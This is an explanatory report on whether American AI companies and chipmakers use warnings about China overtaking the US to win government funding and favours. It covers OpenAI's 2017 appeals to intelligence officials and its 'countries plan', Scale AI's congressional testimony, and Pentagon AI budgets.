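# Do AI companies warn that China is overtaking the United States in order to win government money?

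## What the companies claim and what their critics allege

American artificial intelligence (AI) companies and the chipmakers that supply them often tell the US government that China is catching up with the United States in AI or will soon pass it. They usually accompany the warning with a request for funding, lighter regulation, tighter limits on what China can buy, or permission to sell there. Critics in universities, research institutes and the press say the companies give the warning in order to get these things. The dispute mixes the companies' motives with the accuracy of their warnings, though a company's motive doesn't show whether its warning is accurate.

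An overtaking claim is a statement that China is about to catch or pass the United States in AI, or will do so unless Washington acts. The claims company leaders have made vary widely in strength. On 5 November 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race." He complained that American states might produce "50 new regulations" while Beijing subsidised energy for firms that run Chinese chips. Later that day he issued a milder statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America", and the week before he had told a Washington conference that "we are well ahead today", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025).

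In a submission to the White House on 13 March, OpenAI (2025), the developer of ChatGPT, described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". This describes Beijing's ambition, and the year matches a target the Chinese government published in 2017. OpenAI's claims about the present were more modest. It wrote that America "maintains a lead on AI today", that the lead "is not wide and is narrowing", and that R1, a much-discussed model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was "at best on par with several US models".

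Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly argued in a policy paper of 14 May 2026 that America and its allies compete "from a position of great strength" and mainly need to avoid helping China catch up. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, was closer to Huang's view. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he saw a "good chance" that Chinese firms would become "the leaders at some point". None of these statements puts China ahead in every area today. The closest is Huang's remark in August 2025 that China creates the "vast majority of the leading open source models", but it covers only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

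### What "overtaking" can mean

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as overtaking. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, divides the race into compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models), the models themselves, and their applications. Applications can be divided further into how widely a country uses AI, how much of the world market its companies hold, and how its armed forces use the technology. China could lead on any of these five measures and trail on the rest.

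People who say one country has better AI models are usually comparing frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. They measure the gap by how many months the best Chinese model came after the American models it matches. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", said in June 2026 that the United States led by six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose that lead, as Moriarty (2026) reported for Fox Business.

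Comparisons of American and Chinese compute depend on what is counted. A data centre needs both chips and electricity, and China can be far behind in chips while far ahead in electricity. The Astral Codex Ten essay puts total American compute at about ten times China's. An analysis that Anthropic cited in its May 2026 paper put the aggregate computing capacity of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei at four per cent of Nvidia's in 2026, according to The Decoder. Yet in January 2026 Musk predicted that China would far surpass every other country in computing power for AI, as Liang and Chen reported for the trade publication DIGITIMES. He based this on electricity, expecting Chinese power generation to reach nearly three times the American level that year. OpenAI (2025) also cited electricity in an October submission to the White House, which compared the 429 gigawatts of generating capacity that China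 added in 2024 with the 51 added in the United States.

A country can also lose customers without losing its technical lead. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) says Chinese models offer 90% of the capabilities of an American one at a lower price, which is enough for many buyers. Sacks has defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and Huang has spoken of winning 80% of the global AI market. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data, was thinking of war when he told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI three to one. He said the winner would be the country that brought new technology into its armed forces fastest.

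A speaker can offer evidence on one measure and draw a conclusion about another. Huang followed his remark about open models by saying that American companies ought "to be able to address that market", meaning China's.

### The accusation, narrow and wide

The narrow accusation is that AI companies talk up China to obtain public money: grants, loans, loan guarantees, tax credits, government purchases of shares, and government contracts. The wider accusation is that they do it to obtain government favours of any kind. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, expressed the wider version in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

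Besides money, companies ask for regulatory relief, meaning fewer or weaker legal duties on AI developers, including through federal laws that block state ones. Some ask for export controls, the US rules that limit the sale of advanced chips, chipmaking tools or computing services to China. These help a developer if they hold back its Chinese rivals. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Others want permission to sell abroad, including Huang, who has valued the Chinese chip market at $50 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that he was "worried about China" but doubted that chip bans would stop it, according to The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating Chinas AI surge*. Brookings noted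 a newer request in July 2026: American developers want Washington to restrain Chinese companies that train models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a practice called distillation.

OpenAI's submission of March 2025 is a good example because it uses a single warning, about China, to support so many requests. Its proposals fall into five groups: federal pre-emption of state AI laws, export controls, copyright rules that let developers train on protected works, infrastructure, and government adoption of AI. By Transformer's count, China comes up more than 30 times and in every proposal. Only infrastructure and government adoption bear on public money. The rest of the submission, like much of what critics cite, is evidence that companies use the warning to seek favorable policy, but it does little to show that they use it to win government money.

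### The race argument from 2017 to 2026

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives the plan's main targets for 2030, which were for China to be the world's "primary" leader in AI and to have an AI industry worth $150 billion. The State Council also acknowledged that China lagged, in part because it lacked "high-end chips". The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. In 2017, Altman was also telling US intelligence officials that OpenAI needed billions to keep pace with China.

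For the next few years the large internet companies used the argument mostly against regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology firms, collected examples in April 2023. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told Congress in 2018 that consent rules for facial recognition risked leaving American firms behind Chinese ones. A press photographer captured his private notes for the hearing, which included the words "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 the CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper warning that a set of antitrust bills would endanger national security. Former senior defence officials followed with a similar letter. Politico later found that all twelve signatories had ties to organizations that were linked to or had received money from the large technology companies.

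Requests for spending also grew. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up and former Google chief Eric Schmidt led, warned in 2021 that the country was unprepared. It called for more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chips and the machines that make them. After ChatGPT came out that November, some officials came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, was near. They also believed that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage.

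The argument continued under President Trump, even as AI policy was reversed. The day after attending his inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post with the words "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer. Sacks cited DeepSeek's R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI safety. By then, both parties were talking about China in similar terms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican Ted Cruz telling a Senate hearing in May 2025 that "America has to beat China in the AI race", the Democrat Maria Cantwell saying there that "we want to win against China", and Altman asking for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The administration's AI Action Plan that summer opened by describing a race for "global dominance".

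In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's commanding lead was gone. Axios also noted that such a model threatens the prices American developers can charge and the valuations that depend on their technical edge. A company with investors to reassure therefore has some reason to play down Chinese progress. Critics who say the companies warn about China to win government money tend to leave this out.

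### The critics' case

"When the Chips are Down", a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, gives the fullest history of the argument as a lobbying tool. The four argue, as one of them also did in Transformer, that the technology industry has used the story of a race with China to promote a broad agenda that includes export controls, military partnerships and weaker regulation. They add that the story is wrong about what Beijing wants from AI, crowds out other policies, makes cooperation less likely, and might even bring about the race it describes. Ó hÉigeartaigh has written elsewhere that the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes this with approval.

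The documents support the first part of this well, since the same argument appears beside one request after another. The part about Beijing's aims, even if correct, answers only some claims that China is overtaking the United States, because a private Chinese laboratory could match American models even if the state were not racing to AGI. The authors accept that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns" and that others want contracts, looser rules or returns on investment. One of their examples shows how hard these motives are to tell apart. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that the free world's survival depended on a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. He may well have believed all of it, and shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, that invests in chips, data centres and energy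 companies.

The article discloses that Coefficient Giving, a foundation until recently called Open Philanthropy, is Transformer's main funder and also supports the centre where the author is a resident journalist. The same foundation funded CSET and RAND, two research organizations that the article lists among the influences on Biden's China policy. It also once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The article therefore criticizes some organizations that its funder has supported or has close links with, which counts in favour of its independence.

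AI Now's analysis focuses more on corporate power than on China. In 2023 the institute found that the argument about a race with China was being used in antitrust, data privacy and industrial policy to oppose regulation or seek state support. It acknowledged that China's record of surveillance is well documented, and that the Biden administration's 2021 order on competition showed officials had not fully accepted the argument. It also noted that Beijing had toughened antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent. That weakens a 2019 warning by Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, that China would not break up its tech giants, although tougher enforcement does not amount to breaking them up.

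Two years later the AI Now Institute described an "AI arms race 2.0", in which companies were no longer only trying to fend off rules and the government also offered investment, subsidies and export controls. The institute again noted an exception. The chip controls closed a huge market to Nvidia and Oracle and left both "deeply unhappy", which is hard to reconcile with any theory that the industry has a single interest.

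*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the framing largely to state actors and policy pundits who treat AI as a matter of national security. If that is right, companies may often be telling officials what those officials already think. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, by Harding, Turobov and colleagues (2026), brings together diplomats, academics and foundation heads who dispute the arms race metaphor itself. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the newsletter ChinAI, accuses Anthropic of holding its beliefs about China dogmatically. That is nearly the opposite of accusing the company of salesmanship, because it implies that Anthropic believes what it says.

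### Four questions for each case

Particular episodes are easier to judge than the industry as a whole, because there are so many accusations. Judging an episode depends mostly on four questions, which apply to Anthropic and OpenAI as much as to Nvidia or Meta.

Judging a warning requires knowing what the company claimed, on which measure and how firmly, what it asked for, and what evidence existed at the time. The request is sometimes surprising, as when Musk opposed a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models in the same interview where he gave Chinese firms a good chance of leading. Later evidence such as Kimi K3 cannot show that a warning from 2017 was sound when it was given.

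A warning may not be the cause of the policy that follows it. Schmidt's commission asked for tighter chip controls in 2021, and the government imposed them in 2022. But WIRED traced the key work on those controls to people including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. A government may grant a request because the warning persuaded officials, or because people who already shared the belief had moved into office.

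## OpenAI's 2017 appeals to US officials for funding

One of the earliest episodes is also the one that best fits the narrow accusation that AI companies warn about China to win government money. In The New Yorker on 6 April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a state programme to build artificial general intelligence on the scale of the American effort to build the atomic bomb. They reported that he also said OpenAI, then a nonprofit with about 60 employees, needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace.

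When the officials asked Altman how he knew, he replied, "I've heard things," according to Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. Kanchwala (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that Altman made the claim at several meetings and promised proof that he never supplied. An official who looked into the claim found no evidence that the Chinese project existed, and told The Newyorker, "It was just being used as a sales pitch."

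Landymore writes that this official concluded Altman had invented the claim, but the official is not quoted as saying so. Altman could have used a rumour as a sales pitch and still believed it, and the failure to find a Chinese project is little evidence of what he thought. But he was asking for billions and had offered to back up his claim. The officials were also much better placed than a small research laboratory to find out whether Beijing had such a programme. Neither Landymore nor Kanchwala reports a reply from Altman or OpenAI about these meetings.

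### Chinese AI in 2017

Altman's warning had some basis in public fact, since China's State Council published its AI plan in July 2017. He may have exaggerated how alarming the plan was if he first met the officials after its publication, and he had even less evidence for the warning if he met them earlier.

The State Council's plan bore little resemblance to the Manhattan Project, which was secret, pursued one kind of weapon and took only a few years. The State Council published its goals and gave the country thirteen years to reach them. The plan also admitted that China lagged, so a reader could fairly have told Washington that China had large ambitions and a long way to go. The claim that Beijing was already running a crash programme for AGI required separate evidence, which Altman could not provide.

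In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman had already written to Elon Musk that AI needed a Manhattan Project, Marantz told the interviewer David Remnick in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. The enemy in the original Manhattan Project was Nazi Germany. Marantz said that in Altman's version it was China when the subject was national security and Google when it was business. Kanchwala similarly describes Altman stressing urgency and national competition to government officials, and the need for careful international coordination to people worried about AI's dangers.

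This is stronger evidence of salesmanship than the vague answer about having heard things, because the case for OpenAI stayed the same while the threat changed with the audience. It doesn't prove bad faith, since Altman could have feared both Google and the Chinese government and mentioned whichever one his listeners cared about.

### The countries plan

OpenAI needed money in 2017. Musk, its main financial backer, was pulling away and left in early 2018. In autumn 2017, OpenAI's leaders discussed raising money from several governments at once, an idea known inside the company as the "countries plan".

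In an article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of The Wall Street Journal traced the appeals to a presentation to OpenAI's leadership on avoiding an arms race. The presenter was an ethics and policy adviser hired by Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and now chief executive of Anthropic. The adviser proposed that OpenAI coordinate with other AI companies, then help bring them and the US government together, and eventually work towards an international agreement on advanced AI. This gave Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now OpenAI's president, the idea that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments.

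Amodei asked which ones. Brockman answered that it would be the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), to avoid upsetting the world order. Amodei thought selling AGI to Russia and China was close to treason and considered resigning.

In Farrow and Marantz's harsher account, Brockman wanted OpenAI to enrich itself by playing world powers against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. The adviser, Page Hedley, told them that Brockman's thinking seemed to be, in Hedley's words, "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?"

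Five people told Kevin Roose, writing in The Atlantic in late September 2026, that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed auctioning the rights to OpenAI's future AGI among the United States and other major powers. They reasoned that AGI would matter so much to national security that governments would eventually take it from any private company, so OpenAI might as well sell it early and use the money to build it. This makes their motive look less cynical, but they would still have been asking governments to pay for something that did not exist. *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (IBTimes UK, 2026) covers Roose's account in English, and *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* (龙) summarizes it more fully in Chinese.

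### Why Clark called it a prisoner's dilemma

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, called the plan "a prisoner's dilemma" in which every country would have to fund OpenAI, and said that it "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous".

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by making one choice whatever the other side does, but if both make it, they end up worse off than if neither had. The table applies this to two governments deciding whether to fund OpenAI. The numbers only rank the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American result first and the Chinese second.

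| | China pays | China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pays** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **United States refuses** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If China pays OpenAI, the United States gets its second-worst outcome by paying too and its worst by refusing, because a rival would then have privileged access to a decisive technology. If China refuses, the United States could also refuse and be fairly content, but it would gain the advantage for itself by paying. Each country therefore does better by paying, whatever the other does. Both pay, neither gains a lead, and both would have been better off keeping their money. OpenAI is not a player in this table, but it receives money in three of the four cells, including from both governments in the cell where they end up.

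This works only if governments believe that AGI is coming and that OpenAI is likely to build it, since otherwise they lose nothing by refusing. That was hard to believe in 2017, when OpenAI was a laboratory of 60 people. The governments must also be unable to make a binding agreement with each other, since otherwise they could both agree to refuse. Hedley's proposal pointed towards such an agreement, whereas Brockman's idea would have earned OpenAI more if the governments failed to reach one.

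Altman's pitch to the intelligence officials had a similar logic. If China had already begun an AGI Manhattan Project, the left-hand column of the table applied, and Washington could choose only between the two worse results. Here, though, China would have been funding its own project rather than OpenAI's.

In the meetings, Altman presented China as a threat that justified American funding, while Brockman's countries plan treated it as a possible customer. This inconsistency might suggest that OpenAI's leaders didn't take the Chinese threat very seriously, but it may instead reflect a difference of opinion between Altman and Brockman.

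### How the plan ended and what OpenAI disputes

OpenAI dropped the plan some months later, after employees threatened to quit, according to The New Yorker. A junior researcher remembered thinking at a meeting about the plan that it was insane. Hedley told the magazine that Altman always gave more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the argument that the plan might cause a war between great powers. According to 龙's summary of The Atlantic's account, OpenAI instead shelved the plan because Microsoft became a funder. But Microsoft's first investment, of $1 billion, was not announced until 2019, which is rather late to explain why OpenAI abandoned the plan within months. Perhaps staff opposition stopped the plan and Microsoft's money later removed any reason to revive it.

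OpenAI accepts that its leaders discussed something like this. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* reports that the company called The New Yorker's description "ridiculous" and said that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about ways to encourage cooperation between nations. A spokesperson later told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Marantz said in the WNYC Studios interview that one of OpenAI's defences was that it had talked about giving the technology to other countries, not selling it.

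If OpenAI is right, the table above is wrong, because governments might each prefer jointly funding a shared project to any other outcome, and they would then face no dilemma. So the disagreement is mainly about whether governments would have been partners or rival bidders, and how seriously OpenAI's leadership took the idea.

Two pieces of evidence count against OpenAI's version. Clark's description is entirely about funding, and in December 2017 Amodei emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives to object that the plan would intensify an arms race, might lead to human rights atrocities and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. These would be strange objections if everyone understood the proposal as a way to bring nations together. But the passage that 龙 quotes does not mention a sale, so it doesn't settle whether the plan involved payment.

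The reporters differ on how serious the plan was. In the article To Vima carried, Hagey and Jin wrote that the idea was "briefly batted around", which is close to OpenAI's own wording. The New Yorker reported that it was popular with executives.

### How far to trust the accounts

There is better evidence for the countries plan than for the meetings with intelligence officials. Three news organizations investigated the plan, two of the witnesses gave their names, and OpenAI concedes part of the story. The New Yorker's reporters also say they reviewed documents from the time. *The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself*, a commentary on their article, lists some of what they obtained, including more than 200 pages of private notes kept by Amodei and a 70-page dossier that Sutskever compiled on Altman and Brockman.

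Much of this comes from people with reasons to dislike OpenAI. Clark left with Amodei to help found Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for customers and investors. Amodei runs Anthropic, and PC Gamer describes Clark as its head of policy. Amodei also hired Hedley. Three newspapers and magazines may therefore be relying partly on the same few witnesses, although Hagey and Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies. Amodei's email is harder to dismiss as a competitor's attack, because he wrote it three years before he left OpenAI.

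The reporting on the meetings depends on intelligence officials whom The New Yorker did not name. They had no obvious stake in the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes them more credible than a competitor would be. But readers can't tell how senior the official was who checked the claim, how thorough the check was, or whether anyone took notes. The article also appeared nine years after the first meeting, so witnesses may have sharpened a phrase like "I've heard things" in the retelling. They are less likely to have misremembered that Altman made the same claim several times and never produced the promised proof.

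Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than 100 people, and to Altman more than a dozen times. Farrow said in the WNYC Studios interview that Altman's rivals, including intermediaries for Musk, had pushed allegations about his private life. The reporters spent months investigating and found nothing to support the most serious of them. This suggests they did not simply print whatever Altman's enemies supplied, though it doesn't confirm what the officials told them.

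### What OpenAI received

Altman appears to have got nothing from the government for his warning. Landymore and Kanchwala both describe the request for billions, but neither mentions a resulting grant or contract. The countries plan raised no money either. OpenAI got a large investment from Microsoft two years later. In early 2026, OpenAI agreed to do classified work for the Pentagon, but that deal followed a quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of AI, and these accounts don't connect it to what Altman told officials in 2017.

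OpenAI's 2017 appeals support the accusation that an AI company used an unproven claim about China to seek public money. They don't support the idea that such claims work, since an official checked this one and wasn't persuaded. OpenAI was then a small nonprofit losing its main backer, years before ChatGPT. In the WNYC Studios interview, Farrow linked the old talk of pitting powers against each other to Altman's more recent fundraising in the Middle East, though he acknowledged that raising money there has become standard in Silicon Valley. When OpenAI asked Washington to support its data centres in 2025, it was far larger and could point to Chinese models and power stations that anyone could examine.

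## Scale AI, Palantir and the growth of military AI spending

In 2017, OpenAI asked officials to fund a laboratory that had nothing to sell them. By contrast, the US government is a major customer of both Scale AI, which supplies training data, and Palantir, whose software helps armies and intelligence agencies analyse data. When the head of either company tells Washington that China is pulling ahead in military AI, he is also making a case for buying his company's products.

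### Wang's testimony in July 2023

Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder, told a House Armed Services subcommittee on 18 July 2023 that China was on track to spend "roughly three times the U.S. Government on AI" that year. According to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), he then proposed a five-part plan: more investment, better use of the Pentagon's data, testing of AI models, new experimental programmes and training for the workforce. He also told members that Scale annotated data for the government, was building a platform to evaluate language models and had opened an AI centre in St Louis. Scale was therefore already active in at least three of the five areas where he wanted the government to do more.

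The threefold claim rests on a poor comparison between spending in China's whole AI market, including by private buyers, and the budget of one government. Wang took the Chinese figure from *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023), a short item by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. It reported a forecast by the market research firm IDC that spending in China's AI industry would reach $14.75 billion that year. IDC also expected China to account for only about a tenth of world spending, so a comparison of the Chinese and American markets would very probably have shown the United States ahead.

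Wang made a second comparison when members questioned him. He estimated that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, spent one to two per cent of its budget on AI, while the Pentagon spent 0.1 to 0.2 per cent (Defense One, 2023). His source for Chinese military spending was *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Harnessed Lightning* had reached a different conclusion.

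They searched 18,354 public Chinese equipment contracts from April to November 2020 and found that 343, or 1.9 per cent, were related to AI or autonomy. They applied that share to the roughly $86 billion that the PLA spends on equipment and estimated that at least $1.6 billion a year goes to AI and autonomy. Earlier CSET work had suggested that China spent at most $2.7 billion on military AI research. These figures are about 0.8 and 1.3 per cent of China's official military budget of $209 billion, so the lower is below Wang's range and the higher is near the bottom of it.

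A larger problem with Wang's comparison is that his percentage fits American spending only if unmanned and autonomous systems are left out. CSET put Pentagon spending on AI in 2020 at $800 million to $1.3 billion, with another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for those systems. More than a third of the Chinese contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, so a fair comparison has to include such systems on both sides. The American total is then $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, which is at least close to the Chinese estimate and may be well above it. CSET judged Chinese spending "likely on par" with that of the US military.

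Wang was still right that the PLA devoted a larger share of its budget to AI, because its budget was so much smaller. The researchers warned that China's most expensive projects were probably secret. But the study did not find that China was outspending the American military.

Another witness that morning, Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute think tank, was less alarmed. He said that until recently he had not been confident of an American advantage, but that language models might be shifting the competition back in America's favour. He too thought the country was spending too little on its military.

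### The newspaper advertisement

Wang's advertisement in The Washington Post in January 2025 directed readers to a letter to President Trump, which Scale AI also put on its website. In it he made five requests:

1. Spend more on AI than China's government does, and shift the money towards computing power and data.
2. Set up a task force to review regulations that affect the AI workforce.
3. Make every federal agency "AI-ready" by 2027, chiefly by putting its data in order.
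4. Launch a plan for the cheapest energy in the world.
5. Regulate AI sector by sector, with a federal standards body developing tests for advanced models.

The first request would help Scale most directly. Wang wrote that leading technology companies put about 60 per cent of their AI investment into computing power, 30 per cent into data and 10 per cent into algorithms, while the government put 90 per cent into algorithms. If Washington copied the companies, the share going to data, which is Scale's business, would rise from at most 10 per cent to about 30 per cent. Agencies might also hire Scale to prepare their data for AI or to test models. The energy plan would mostly help other companies.

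Wang now said that China's government outspent America's by about ten times on "AI implementation and adoption", and gave no source. This doesn't contradict the threefold claim, which concerned all spending on AI. The new figure matches the ratio between the shares of their military budgets that, according to Wang in 2023, the two countries spent on AI. If he took it from those shares, he treated a ratio between percentages as a ratio between sums of money.

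Wang also conceded in the letter that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023, when he warned Congress about Chinese spending, but were no longer that far behind. He called American commercial systems the best in the world and blamed the government for using AI too little. In *Statement by Alexandr Wang*, presented to another House committee in April 2025, Wang (2025) described his subject as how to "stay ahead of China". He usually complained about how slowly the American government was buying and using AI, and only sometimes about who had the better technology.

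### Karp's choice between two owners

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, makes a broader argument with fewer numbers. Transformer quotes him as saying "it's either: we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI", and he concludes that the United States must dominate. Karp doesn't say how close China is, so this is barely a claim that China is overtaking the United States, and nobody can check it against a budget or a test of models. He also leaves out the possibility that several countries will have capable military AI, as several have missiles and satellites. By presenting only two outcomes, he implies that no American lead would be large enough to justify spending less.

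### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and its fifteen members published their final report in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, the chairman, still owned a large stake in Google's parent company. Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, and Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud computing business. Eric Horvitz worked at Microsoft and Andrew Moore at Google's cloud division. The vice-chairman, Robert Work, was a former deputy secretary of defence, and the rest included scientists, investors and former officials.

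In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for orders under a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. People from all four companies had served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Few other American companies could do the work, however, so the contract is weak evidence that serving on the commission helped them win business.

The commissioners warned that without action the United States would "likely lose its leadership position in AI to China in the next decade", as quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. The forecast runs to 2031, so it can't be judged yet. They wanted the Pentagon to increase its AI research spending fivefold, to about $8 billion a year by 2025. They also wanted civilian agencies' AI research budgets to double every year until they reached $32 billion.

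Washington followed much of the commission's advice that did not concern military budgets. It introduced chip controls in 2022, subsidised American chip factories under a law passed that year, and in 2024 began a trial of shared computing for university researchers. But the Pentagon asked for only $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, less than a quarter of the commission's target for the following year.

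Responsible Statecraft notes that Schmidt founded White Stork, a start-up developing AI attack drones for Ukraine, in August 2023. That was more than two years after the commission's report appeared, so it is weak evidence of what he hoped to gain from the commission's advice.

### What the Pentagon asked for and what companies received

The Pentagon's requests grew slowly until 2025 and then very quickly, partly because officials began to present drones and AI together.

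| Fiscal year | Request | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about $0.8 billion | AI |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | autonomous systems and AI |
| 2027 | $102.5 billion | drones, defences against drones, AI infrastructure and other AI projects |

The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) breaks down the last figure in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Drones and related systems account for $53.6 billion, AI infrastructure for $46 billion and smaller AI programmes for $2.9 billion. Almost all the drone money was for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) said this appeared to be the largest one-year increase for any defence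 programme or office.

Congress has not provided the money. The whole $102.5 billion was part of a $350 billion package that Republicans would have had to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bare Senate majority approve budget measures. Only $1 billion of the drone office's request was in the ordinary budget, according to Breaking Defense (2026). President Trump was still calling for the package on 12 November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*). A week later Republicans had given up hope of passing it, and many did not want to spend their last days in power adding to the national debt (Santaliz, 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*). The ordinary defence bill would provide $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the drone office, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's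 summary, *Defense, 2027*.

The Pentagon may take a long time to spend money that Congress provides. Almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law passed, it had committed only half of the law's defence money, as senators complained in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

Contract announcements similarly overstate what companies receive, because they usually give a ceiling, the most that agencies may order over the life of the contract. Agencies can order far less. Scale's best-known agreement, from 2022, had a ceiling of $249 million. Palantir's largest, signed with the Army in August 2025, allows up to $10 billion over ten years. It combined about 75 existing contracts, so part of that sum was business Palantir already had.

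The Pentagon's awards to the developers of frontier models show how far a contract's ceiling can exceed the money committed. OpenAI won an agreement worth up to $200 million in June 2025, but the Pentagon committed about $2 million at signing. Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI won agreements with the same ceiling in July. The four ceilings total $800 million, but the government had not promised to spend that amount or paid it to the companies.

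Younger defence companies also say that they get little of the total. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, puts the defence technology sector's share of Pentagon contract money at less than one per cent. He works for Onebrief, which sells military planning software, and he discloses that the company has a commercial interest in the funding he is asking for. The low figure helps his case, but it also suggests that warnings about China have not yet won the sector as a whole a large share of military spending.

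### Did the warnings raise the budgets?

Wang's testimony, the best-known of his warnings about China, came too late to explain either the Biden administration's request for $1.8 billion or Scale's $249 million agreement. The administration published its request in March 2023, four months before he testified, and he acknowledged to the subcommittee that it was a record. Scale had won its agreement the year before. Wang had been warning about China since before then, so his earlier efforts may have helped.

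Some officials were already worried. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military. Before Wang spoke at the 2023 hearing, Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said China was devoting almost ten times as large a share of its military budget to AI as the United States. Khanna may have got that figure from Wang, who gave the same ratio later that morning. Witnesses normally submit written statements in advance, so Khanna's remark is weak evidence that Congress needed no persuading.

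Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman, said he was convinced that the Chinese Communist Party would probably use AI "for evil" if it won the competition. A legislator with that fear would support more military AI whether China was spending three times as much as the United States or half as much.

China was one of several reasons for the much larger 2027 request. The drone office absorbed Replicator, a 2023 programme that the Pentagon had presented as a counter to China, according to Defense One (2026). But Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, justified the request by saying that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", DefenseScoop (2026) reported. His department also cited lessons from recent conflicts to justify the drones, and defended the AI infrastructure by arguing that buying processors piecemeal was wasteful. The Senate Appropriations Committee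 listed Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China when it explained its own spending plans.

Companies can also influence a budget through people in government. Transformer points out that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, was once a managing director at Scale, that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, has advised Karp, and that David Sacks has invested in Palantir. These ties gave the companies better access than a newspaper advertisement could, but they don't show that the companies changed anyone's mind. Kratsios had served in the first Trump administration before Scale hired him, and Scale may have hired him partly because he already shared its views on AI.

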